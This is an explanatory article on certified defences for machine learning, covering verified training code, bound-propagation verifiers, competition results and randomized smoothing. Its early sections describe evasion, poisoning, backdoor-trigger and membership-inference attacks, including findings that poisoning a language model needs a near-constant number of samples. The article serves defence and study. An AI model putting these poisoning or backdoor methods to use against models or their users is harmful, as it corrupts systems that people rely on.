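# Certified defences for machine learning: robustness, privacy and poisoning guarantees alongside correct software

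## What can go wrong in a model whose code is correct

A certified defence against attacks is a way of training or running a machine-learning model that comes with a proof. The proof shows that no change in a specified set, to the model's input or its training data, can move the model's behaviour past a stated limit. Robustness certificates cover small changes to an input. Differential privacy limits how much any single training record can affect the outcome of training, and poisoning certificates cover training data that an attacker has corrupted. All three address failures that remain even when the code has no bugs.

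### From photographs to predictions

Suppose a hospital wants a program to sort photographs of moles into "harmless" and "refer". Its staff collect photographs of moles from 10,000 patients, shrink each one to a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, and ask a dermatologist to label them. A training program M uses this labelled dataset D to compute the model's parameters θ, which are a list of numbers. Once the hospital installs the model, a doctor can enter a new image x and get the label f(x, θ).

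```
COLLECTION          TRAINING          DEPLOYMENT
dataset D   ----->  θ = M(D)  ----->  image x --> f(x, θ) --> label
    ^                                    ^                      |
    |                                    |                      v
poisoning                             evasion            privacy attacks
    |                                    |
    +------------- backdoor -------------+
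```

Training is a search for good parameters. For each image the program computes a loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the dermatologist's label, and it looks for the θ with the smallest average loss over the 10,000 images. In the notation of Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, each step takes a small batch B of images and replaces θ by

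θ − (α/|B|) Σ ∇θ L(f(xᵢ, θ), yᵢ).

Here L is the loss, yᵢ is the label of image xᵢ, the gradient ∇θ L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α sets the step size. The rule has no term for images near those in D or for the honesty of whoever supplied a label, and it does not limit what θ reveals about a patient.

### What a proof about the code covers

In the simplest case, verifying software means writing a specification (an exact statement of what the program must do), the program, and a proof that the program meets the specification on every permitted input. The proof always relies on some assumptions, such as that the processor adds correctly.

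Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, did this for training code. They used Lean, a proof assistant in which people write programs, theorems and proofs together, and which checks every logical step. Their introductory example is softplus, the function log(1 + eˣ). The specification requires a program that returns the derivative of softplus at every real x. Their first attempt, which is deliberately faulty, returns 1/(1 + eˣ). When they try to prove it correct, Lean reduces the task to showing that 1/(1 + eˣ) equals eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which is false and so can't be proved. The right-hand side is the true derivative, and once they put it into the program, the same proof steps succeed. Testing the faulty version only at x = 0 would not have revealed the error, since both expressions equal one half there.

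Their full system, Certigrad, comes with a proof that the average of the gradients it returns equals the true gradient of the expected loss. The proof concerns an average because some models make random choices while they compute, so the gradient varies from run to run. It covers every model that a user can build from the system's parts, provided the model meets conditions such as differentiability. Writing the proof exposed two mistakes in a short piece of code that stores intermediate results. Certigrad trained a model of handwritten digits as well as Google's TensorFlow did, but took 7% longer per pass through the data.

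The assumptions deserve as much attention as the theorem. Selsam and colleagues reason about real numbers, while the running program uses rounded ones, and they leave the matrix arithmetic to Eigen, a library they did not verify. They also take standard mathematical facts as axioms, and one wrong axiom can invalidate the proof: the rule that x/x = 1, without the condition that x is not zero, lets one prove that 0 = 1. Verified software outside machine learning also depends on assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, on an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, lists the hardware, the cache-management code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code among the proof's assumptions.

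The more recent *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) extends what is verified. It provides optimisers and whole training loops in Lean, and proves for a supported class of models that the program computes derivatives correctly. The proof does not cover the routines that run on graphics processors, and the boundaries where it stops are marked.

A proof that code computes the right gradient holds for any dataset, including one that an attacker has altered. *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (2020) distinguishes three reasons why a machine-learning application may fail: insufficient training data, a flaw in the design of the learning algorithm, and an error in its implementation. The gradient proof rules out implementation errors, but not the other two causes.

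### Attacks that need no bug

NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur and by what the attacker controls. An evasion attack changes an input to a deployed model in order to alter its answer. Urban, in *Machine Learning Interpretability and Verification*, reproduces the standard demonstration, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2015. They took the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, rather than the parameters as in training, and kept only its sign. They then moved every pixel by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, in the direction that raises the loss. The network labelled the original picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3%. On handwritten digits, a larger step of 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9%. The attack depends on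 accurate differentiation, so a bug in the gradient code would, if anything, make it less effective.

In a poisoning attack, someone who controls part of the training set inserts or modifies records. The program fits the false records as closely as the true ones, because its specification is to minimise the loss on whatever training data it receives. Some attackers want to ruin the whole model, while others want it to classify one particular mole as harmless and otherwise work normally. In what NIST calls clean-label poisoning, the attacker can alter the images but not the labels, so a dermatologist who checks every label may not catch the attack.

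A backdoor attack combines a change to the training data with a change to the later input. A dishonest contributor might add a white square to the corner of a few dozen photographs of dangerous moles and get them into D with the label "harmless". If the attack works, the model learns to label any photograph with the square "harmless". The hospital's accuracy tests look normal, since no test image has a square. In experiments on fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that success depended mainly on the absolute number of poisoned samples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. A guarantee that an attacker controls under 1% of the data is therefore not very reassuring when the dataset is large, and it makes sense for a certificate to state its limit as a number of records.

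Privacy attacks extract information about the training data without changing the model's behaviour. In membership inference, the attacker guesses whether a particular record was used in training. Models are often more confident on examples they trained on, so an attacker who has a patient's photograph can submit it, compare the model's confidence with its confidence on similar images, and guess whether the patient was in the hospital's collection. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker tries to recover the content of the training records. Both attacks can work through ordinary queries. Encrypting the data during training does not prevent them, because, as NIST points out, a model may still reveal the data through its outputs even if training kept it confidential.

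### Testing and proof

Running known attacks against a model and repairing what they break has a poor record as a defence. NIST describes a history of defences that seemed to work against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues later defeated thirteen defences by designing an attack for each.

If an attacker may raise or lower each of the 784 pixels by one grey level, or leave it unchanged, a single photograph has up to 3⁷⁸⁴ variants, about 10³⁷⁴. Testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them. An attack searches that set cleverly, but its failure shows only that this search found nothing. The developers of seL4 similarly say of ordinary programs that testing can show only that bugs exist, while verification can prove that there are none. Urban explains that the worst input an attack finds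 gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while a proof gives an upper bound.

Two words describe how far one can rely on a method of proof. A sound method never declares a false property true. A complete method, given enough time, proves every property that is true. A sound but incomplete method can therefore return "not proved" for an image that no attack could change, and the user cannot tell whether the model is weak or the method is. (The literature's talk of false positives needs care here. *SoK* (2020), a survey of robustness certificates, counts a certified image as a positive, so that the failure is a false negative; *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) treats it as a false alarm, hence a false positive.)

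Completeness is hard to achieve because deciding exactly whether a neural network is robust is an NP-complete problem, and no known method has a running time that stays manageable as networks grow. *SoK* adds that even approximation is hard, since unless P = NP, no fast method can certify some fixed fraction of the true safe distance for every network. Most practical certificates give up completeness and keep soundness, because an unsound certificate would provide little more assurance than a test.

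### The general form of a certificate

Nearly everything that follows in this field fits one sentence:

for every x′ in B(x), property P holds.

Here x is what an attacker might change, B(x) is the set of its permitted variants, and P is the promised property. Sosnin and colleagues make the same statement about training data, with a dataset in place of x: for every altered dataset in the permitted set, the parameters that result from training on it satisfy P. The main cases differ in their choice of x, B(x) and P.

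| Case | What changes | What stays fixed | What the certificate promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test input | The image x, by at most a distance r | The trained parameters θ | The model gives x′ the same label as x |
| One training record | One record in D | The training algorithm and the distribution of its random noise | The probability of any outcome of training changes by no more than a limit set by ε and δ |
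| Several training records | Up to n records in D | The test image and the training algorithm; in some methods also the starting parameters and the order of the data | The model trained on D′ gives the test image the same label |

Unlike the guarantees in the other rows, differential privacy (the middle row) concerns probabilities, because the training algorithm is random by design. For any set S of outcomes, the probability that training on D gives a result in S is at most e^ε times the probability for D′, plus δ. This guarantee also holds for every possible dataset D, while the others concern the particular image or dataset at hand.

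A certificate can depend on many things staying fixed. Sosnin and colleagues warn that their certificates are valid only if the altered training run starts from the same parameters, processes records in the same order and uses the same settings as the original. A backdoor attack changes both the dataset and the test image, so a certificate that holds either one fixed does not cover it.

### Threat models and distances

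The threat model B(x) is the exact set of changes that we assume the attacker can make. Security researchers also distinguish a white-box attacker, who fully knows the model and its training, from a black-box attacker, who can only submit queries. This distinction does not matter for a deterministic certificate, because knowledge helps an attacker find a damaging x′ in the set, and the certificate proves that the set contains none.

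The size of a change to an image depends on how distance is measured, so a radius must be stated with its measure. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, each with a value from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ distance between two such images is the largest change in any single pixel. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.01 and the ℓ2 distance is √784 × 0.01 = 0.28. Changing one pixel by 0.28 gives the same ℓ2 distance but an ℓ∞ distance 28 times as large.

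Neither distance matches human judgement very well. If a nurse tilts the camera by a few degrees, many pixels along the edge of the mole change sharply, and the new photograph may lie far outside B(x) even though any dermatologist would give the same diagnosis. If r is very large, B(x) also includes images of different moles, which should have a different label.

For datasets the usual measure is the number of records that differ. Here too the details of the threat model matter. Sosnin and colleagues distinguish an attacker who may shift up to n records by a bounded amount, the removal of up to n records, and the replacement of up to n records with anything at all. A certificate for ten removals gives no protection against ten replacements. (Papers on robustness often write ε for the size of a change to an image, which has nothing to do with the ε of differential privacy; hence the letter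 r here.)

### Certified accuracy

The certified radius of a prediction is the largest change, in a stated measure, for which someone has proved that the prediction stays the same. Researchers score a whole model by its certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the certificate holds at a stated size of change. The following example uses five invented test images and an ℓ2 change of 0.25.

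| Image | True label | Model's label | Certified radius | Counts at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmless | harmless | 0.60 | yes |
| 2 | refer | refer | 0.30 | yes |
| 3 | harmless | harmless | 0.10 | no |
| 4 | refer | harmless | 0.90 | no |
| 5 | refer | refer | none | no |

The model classifies four of the five images correctly, so its ordinary accuracy is 80%. Its certified accuracy is 40% at a radius of 0.25 and would fall to 20% at 0.5. Image 4 has the largest certified radius but doesn't count towards certified accuracy, because the model misclassifies it and the certificate proves only that this wrong prediction stays the same within the radius.

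Suppose a tester attacks the model with changes of up to 0.25, succeeds on image 3 and fails on image 5. The accuracy under attack is 60%. The model's true worst-case accuracy is either 40% or 60%, depending on whether a damaging change to image 5 exists. The tester found none, but the proof method could not rule one out. The calculation for poisoning is the same, with a number of records in place of the distance. Certified accuracy at ten records is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and would still label correctly whichever ten records an attacker had changed.

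Each certified radius applies to one image and one trained model, so the hospital has to compute a new certificate for each photograph a doctor submits. No one has a true label to check the prediction against when the model makes it. The certificate can show that small changes to the photograph would not have altered the answer, but how likely the answer is to be right still depends on the model's ordinary accuracy.

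## Proving robustness by bounding every layer of a network

To certify a photograph, the hospital has to prove that no image in B(x) gets a different label. Its classifier computes a score for "refer" and a score for "harmless", and returns the label with the higher score. Suppose the photograph gets "refer". The hospital must then prove that y = score(refer) − score(harmless) stays above zero for every image in B(x). A classifier with ten labels needs nine such proofs, one for each rival label. Bound propagation starts from the permitted range of each pixel, computes limits on the values of each layer in turn, and ends with a lower limit on y.

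Most of the networks that people verify in this way alternate two operations. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants. The function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) then sets negative results to zero. The following network has a single input x in place of the 784 pixels:

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) + 0.5, for x in [−1, 1].

We need to prove that y is positive. This is easy to check by hand. As x increases from −1 to 0, y rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and then stays there, so its minimum is 0.5. A function of 784 variables cannot be plotted, so a verifier has to prove that the output is positive by calculating with bounds.

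### Intervals

Interval bound propagation keeps a lowest and a highest value for every neuron (every intermediate number in the network). Since x lies in [−1, 1], x + 1 lies in [0, 2], and so does ReLU(x + 1). ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1]. Combining the smallest first term with the largest second term gives the smallest y these limits allow, 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the proof fails even though the claim is true.

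The first term is 0 only at x = −1, and the second is 1 only at x = 1. Interval arithmetic does not track that both terms depend on the same x, so it allows a combination of values that no input can produce. In a deep network this happens at every layer, and later layers magnify the error from earlier ones.

Intervals are popular anyway because bounding a whole network with them takes only about as much compute as running it twice. Suppose a linear layer has weights W and biases b, and its inputs have midpoints c and can each deviate from them by at most the corresponding entry of r. The outputs then have midpoints Wc + b and maximum deviations |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Applying ReLU to both ends of each output interval gives the input intervals for the next layer.

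### Linear bounds

CROWN (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) bounds each neuron with two linear functions of the input instead of two numbers.

1. Intervals show that x + 1 is never negative, so ReLU(x + 1) equals x + 1 exactly. A neuron like this, whose input can't change sign, is called stable.
2. The input of ReLU(x) runs from −1 to 1, so this neuron is unstable. For an unstable neuron whose input z runs from l to u, the straight line between the end points lies above the ReLU: ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). Here that gives ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5.
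3. Substituting both into the formula for y gives y ≥ (x + 1) − (0.5x + 0.5) + 0.5 = 0.5x + 1. The upper line is the right one to use because ReLU(x) enters with a minus sign.
4. A linear function has its minimum at an end of the range. At x = −1 the bound is 0.5, which proves the claim and happens to equal the true minimum.

The improvement comes from keeping x as a symbol until the last step, so that the x in one term can partly cancel the x in the other. For an image x₀ whose pixels may each change by up to r, the last step is to compute the minimum of a·x + b, which is a·x₀ + b − r Σ|aᵢ|.

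An upper bound on y needs a line below ReLU(x), and αx works for every α between 0 and 1. This gives y ≤ (1 − α)x + 1.5, which is at most 2.5 − α. With α = 0 this is no better than intervals, while α = 1 gives the exact maximum of 1.5. A later version called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of search used in training. Every slope in the range gives a valid bound, so a poor search can make the bound looser but not false.

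Another family of methods encloses the possible values in a zonotope. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which applies such methods to language models, defines a zonotope as the set of all points c + Gβ, where c is the centre, G is a matrix of generators and each entry of β ranges over [−1, 1]. In the example, x is β₁. The lines 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5 enclose ReLU(x), so one can write ReLU(x) as 0.5β₁ + 0.25 + 0.25β₂, where the new symbol β₂ accounts for the error. Then y = 1.25 + 0.5β₁ − 0.25β₂, which lies between 0.5 and 2. Each unstable neuron adds another generator. Implementers can limit the number of generators to save time, but this reduces precision, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes.

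| Method | Lower bound on y | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Zonotope | 0.5 | 2 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Intervals after a split at x = 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| True range | 0.5 | 1.5 |

### Splitting the problem

The fifth row of the table shows that intervals are enough if the verifier first splits the range of x in half. For x in [−1, 0], ReLU(x + 1) lies in [0, 1] and ReLU(x) is exactly 0, so y ≥ 0 − 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. For x in [0, 1], ReLU(x + 1) lies in [1, 2] and ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1], so y ≥ 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The two halves cover every permitted x, so y ≥ 0.5 for all of them.

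Branch and bound turns this into a general procedure. The verifier computes a lower bound on y over the whole set and stops if the bound is positive. If not, it looks for a counterexample, an input in the set for which y is not positive, and stops if it finds one. If it finds none, it splits the set and repeats the process on each part, dropping any part whose bound is positive.

A verifier can split the range of an input, as above, when the network has few inputs. Halving the range of each of 784 pixels would create 2⁷⁸⁴ parts, so for images most verifiers split on unstable neurons instead. In one branch the neuron's input is at least 0 and in the other it is at most 0, so the ReLU is linear in each. (In the example the two kinds of split coincide, because the input of the unstable neuron is x itself.) Once every unstable neuron has been split, the network is linear within each branch, and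 linear programming finds the exact minimum of its output there. Branch and bound is therefore complete as well as sound, given enough time.

A condition on a neuron deep inside the network doesn't translate into a simple range for each pixel. β-CROWN handles such conditions by adding them to the bound with a multiplier. In the branch x ≤ 0, for instance, y equals x + 1.5. Without that condition, x could be as large as 1 and the upper bound would be 2.5. For β ≥ 0, −βx is never negative in this branch, so y ≤ x + 1.5 − βx is a valid bound, and setting β = 1 lowers the bound to 1.5. Combining β-CROWN with α-CROWN and branch and bound gives α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier of recent years.

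The number of branches can double with every unstable neuron. Fifty unstable neurons can produce about 10¹⁵ branches, which would take about 36 years to check at a million branches a second. Good bounds make verification faster as well as more precise, because they let the verifier discard branches without splitting them further.

### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. Writing a logic puzzle called 3-SAT as a network shows why. The solver must make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c", holds. No known method solves all such puzzles in a time that stays manageable as the list grows.

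Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems built this way. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The clause above becomes ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which, for inputs of exactly 0 or 1, is 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these terms, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. To exclude inputs such as 0.5, a second output sums ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) over all the variables, and the property requires this sum to be zero. Each term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether some input makes the first output 1 and the second 0 could also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

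This result concerns the worst case. Four verifiers in the 2026 competition decided all 100 of these test problems, which had up to 100 variables each. Complete verifiers rely on the networks people care about being easier to verify than the worst case, and one way to make them easier is to train them so that their robustness is simpler to prove.

### Training a network to be provable

For x in [−1, 1], the expression 1.5 − ReLU(−x) gives the same y as the example network. ReLU(−x) lies in [0, 1], so intervals alone show that y lies in [0.5, 1.5], its true range. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on how the weights express a function as well as on the function itself. Li and Nguyen's Relusplitter, another source of test problems for the competition, turns a network into an equivalent one with more unstable neurons, which is harder to verify.

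Certified training adjusts a network's weights to make the proof easier. At each step, the training program propagates the whole set B(xᵢ) through the network, usually with intervals. It then computes the loss from the lowest score that the limits allow for the true label and the highest they allow for every other label. This gives an upper bound on the loss for any image in the set, which gradient descent then reduces. Training on this bound alone tends to produce a network that is easy to certify but not very accurate, so MTL-IBP uses a weighted average of the interval bound and the loss under an actual attack.

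Kaulen used it for the six image classifiers in the following table. Ladner and colleagues report the results. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. A change of 2/255 means every colour value in the image may move by up to two steps out of 255. α,β-CROWN ran for at most 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network.

| Data and permitted change (ℓ∞) | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
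|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Networks trained for accuracy alone exceed 95% on CIFAR-10. Protection against changes of 2/255 lowers ordinary accuracy by roughly ten points, and protection against 8/255 lowers it by nearly forty. Even with this protection, at least a third of the test images lack a certified correct label. A hospital would probably not accept a classifier that makes so many more mistakes on unaltered photographs unless it had a strong reason to expect attacks.

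The undecided images make the networks harder to compare. At 2/255 the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, 60.28% against 66.04% for the narrow one. But if every undecided image turned out to be robust, the wide network would reach 74.61% and the narrow one 72.62%. The wide network may well be the more robust of the two, even though the verifier could not prove it in the time allowed. Over all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts ran out of time, using more than 800 hours of computing without an answer. Kaulen concludes that complete verification is becoming a major bottleneck for certified training, since better training is of limited use if the guarantee takes too long to establish.

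In principle, proving robustness with intervals need not reduce accuracy. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* discusses theorems that extend the result that neural networks can approximate any continuous function. They show that for a given network, there is another that behaves almost identically and can be proved robust with intervals. However, the size of the constructed network probably grows exponentially with the size of the input domain. The theorems therefore leave open whether a network of practical size can have both high accuracy and an interval proof, and training has not yet produced one.

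### Networks with a built-in limit on steepness

Another approach limits how fast the scores can change as the input changes. A network f has Lipschitz constant L if ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs. In the ℓ2 distance, the constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. ReLU has a constant of 1, and multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid constant for the whole network.

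For an ordinary network this product is usually far too large. In the example, the first layer turns x into the pair (x + 1, x), which stretches distances by √2, and the second layer subtracts one from the other, which can stretch them by another √2. The product is 2. Since y = 1.5 at x = 0 and x can move by at most 1, the bound is y ≥ 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the proof fails as it did with intervals. The function's steepest slope is only 1, which would have given the exact minimum of 0.5.

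Designers of Lipschitz networks avoid this problem by constraining each layer from the start, for instance by allowing only weight matrices that preserve the length of every vector. The Lipschitz constant L of the whole network is then at most 1, and certifying a prediction requires no further propagation or search. If the two highest scores differ by g, a change of size r can reduce this gap by at most √2·L·r, so the certified radius is g/(√2·L). With L = 1 and scores of 2.0 for "refer" and 1.3 for "harmless", the radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. A hospital could show this radius next to every prediction with almost no extra computation, whereas branch and bound might run for minutes on one photograph without reaching a result.

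The constraint limits which functions the network can represent. It applies everywhere, including between images that no camera would produce, and it applies to each layer separately. ReLU layers with a constant of 1 cannot represent even |x|, which is never steeper than 1. The usual construction, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), needs two layers that each stretch by √2, and scaling both down to 1 leaves only |x|/2. Many designs therefore replace ReLU with an operation that sorts values in pairs, which can produce |x| exactly. This recovers some of the lost accuracy, but similar images with different labels are still harder to separate when the network's scores cannot change quickly.

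The certified accuracies of Lipschitz networks are not directly comparable with those in the table above, because the two sets of results use different measures of distance. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 0.43, so a Lipschitz certificate would need at least this radius to cover the same set of images.

### What verifiers can decide in 2026

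The annual competition provides the best available evidence of what these methods can do in practice. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for an inconclusive result, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, and the time limits of a benchmark (a set of related instances) should add up to no more than six hours. They rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, whatever the number of instances.

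Eleven teams took part in VNN-COMP 2026. The regular track had 24 benchmarks, each voted for by at least half of the participants, with 467 networks and 3,373 instances in total. A smaller extended track added 245 instances. The previous year's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), lists eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks, so the totals for the two years aren't comparable.

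α,β-CROWN came first. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 refutations. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers, Wehbe and Bak, built it over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. These figures measure the verifiers and not the safety of the networks, since more than a third of α,β-CROWN's answers were counterexamples.

The overall share also depends heavily on one benchmark, safeNLP, which covers small sentence classifiers. It supplied 1,080 of the instances, and α,β-CROWN decided them all. Without safeNLP, the share falls to 91%. The table below shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the other benchmarks.

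| Benchmark | Networks | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 parameters | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million parameters | about 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million parameters, mostly +1 or −1 | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CORA (digits and small photographs) | 0.6–1.1 million parameters | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
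| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million parameters | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Certified training | The six networks above | Small colour images | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 parameters | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The last five rows account for 190 of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN left undecided. The number of parameters does not predict difficulty well: the verifier proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but failed on more than a third of those for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow changes to only a single pixel, which leaves most neurons stable. The organisers of several image benchmarks deliberately removed easy cases. The CIFAR-100 set excludes every image that plain CROWN can certify, and the certified-training set includes 18 instances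 on which α,β-CROWN had already failed after 1,000 seconds. A low share on these benchmarks therefore does not mean that the verifier fails on a typical image.

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks, which advise pilots on how to turn to avoid a collision, has become faster since 2017. When Katz and colleagues first verified them that year, some instances took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

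The entrant SuperSimple helps show how much of this comes from branch and bound. Kaulen wrote it as a baseline that does no splitting. It first attacks the network, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 properties, against 139 for the tools that split the problem. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, it proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN could prove. Whether a user needs branch and bound thus depends on the network, and trying CROWN and α-CROWN first takes little compute.

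### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to bound because they use attention. At each position in a text, the network computes a list of numbers called a query, multiplies it with a list called a key from every other position, and turns the results into weights with the softmax function. The weights determine how much each position contributes to the next layer. Queries and keys both depend on the input, so the verifier has to bound products of two uncertain numbers. If a and b each lie between −1 and 1, the best linear lower bounds on ab are a + b − 1 and −a − b − 1. At a = b = 0, both bounds equal −1, but the product is 0. An attention layer contains many such products, and bounding the softmax adds further error.

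The transformers in the competition are tiny for this reason. They classify CIFAR-10 images with two or three layers and three attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation), and their designers replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. Their accuracy on unaltered images is only about 60%, and each pixel value may change by at most one step out of 255. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not catch a tool that wrongly reports a proof. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, so its result needs independent confirmation.

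Researchers are also developing better bounds for attention. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, work on bounds with adjustable parameters, much as α-CROWN adjusts its slopes. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests several methods on single attention layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. In the second layer, a curved generalisation of zonotopes certified 47.9% of 480 cases at a change of 0.001, while CROWN certified 0.2%. CROWN did better than plain intervals on small models but worse on GPT-2, so results on toy transformers don't necessarily carry over to larger ones. Duong, Le and Nguyen, of the team behind the verifier NeuralSAT, take up the same problem in *ZonoGPT: Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models* (September 2026). An abstract domain is a family of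 sets, such as intervals or zonotopes, with which a verifier encloses a network's values.

Memory also limits the size of the networks that can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard implementations of intervals, CROWN and α-CROWN need all the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds to fit on one graphics processor. They adapt two techniques used to train large models across many processors. This allows larger networks to be verified but does not tighten the bounds.

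It is also unclear what B(x) should contain for text, since a word cannot be changed by 1/255. In the safeNLP benchmark, each box is built from variants of a sentence with the same meaning. A language model converts each variant into a list of numbers, and the box is the smallest one that contains the results. The verifier does not check the language model, only a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons, and each property covers the classifier's behaviour over a whole box. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of these properties and refuted 662. A proof covers every point in the box, but a new paraphrase may fall outside it, where the certificate does not apply.

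## Certifying a prediction by voting over noisy inputs

Randomized smoothing certifies a prediction by running an ordinary classifier f on many noisy copies of an image, taking the most common answer, and computing a certified radius from the size of the majority. It doesn't examine the network's layers, so f can have any design and size, which avoids the main limitation of bound propagation. However, the certificate applies to the vote, not f itself, and has a small chance of being false. Each certificate also requires thousands of runs of f.

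In 2019 Lecuyer and colleagues combined this idea with a proof borrowed from differential privacy to train the first certified classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the largest radius that can be certified from the vote.

### The algorithm

To make a noisy copy of the hospital's photograph x, the program adds to each pixel a random number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give such a copy. Nobody can compute this probability exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it:

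1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common label, say "refer".
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for "refer".
3. From the count, compute a lower limit p on the true probability of "refer". The method for computing p must overshoot the true probability in at most a share α of all experiments. Cohen and colleagues set α to 0.001.
4. If p is above one half, return "refer" with a certified ℓ2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

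Step 2 needs fresh copies because a label that wins one sample tends to have a flattering count in that sample.

A share p of a bell curve lies below the point that is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1 for p = 0.84 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. Suppose σ is 0.5 and "refer" gets 99,100 of the 100,000 votes. The lower limit is then about 0.99, and the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 grey levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

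### Why the vote gives a radius

Suppose an attacker shifts the photograph by δ, so that the noisy copies scatter around x + δ instead of x. We know only that f returns "refer" for at least 99% of the copies around x. It may return "harmless" for the rest, and the proof must allow for the worst possible arrangement of those points.

The attacker benefits most if f returns "harmless" at the points where shifting the input from x to x + δ increases the probability of a noisy copy by the largest factor. This factor depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it grows with that distance. In the worst case, f therefore returns "harmless" for everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ and "refer" for everything on the near side (each side is a half-space). If only 1% of the copies around x fall beyond the boundary, the boundary must lie 2.33 standard deviations from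 x, a distance of 1.16.

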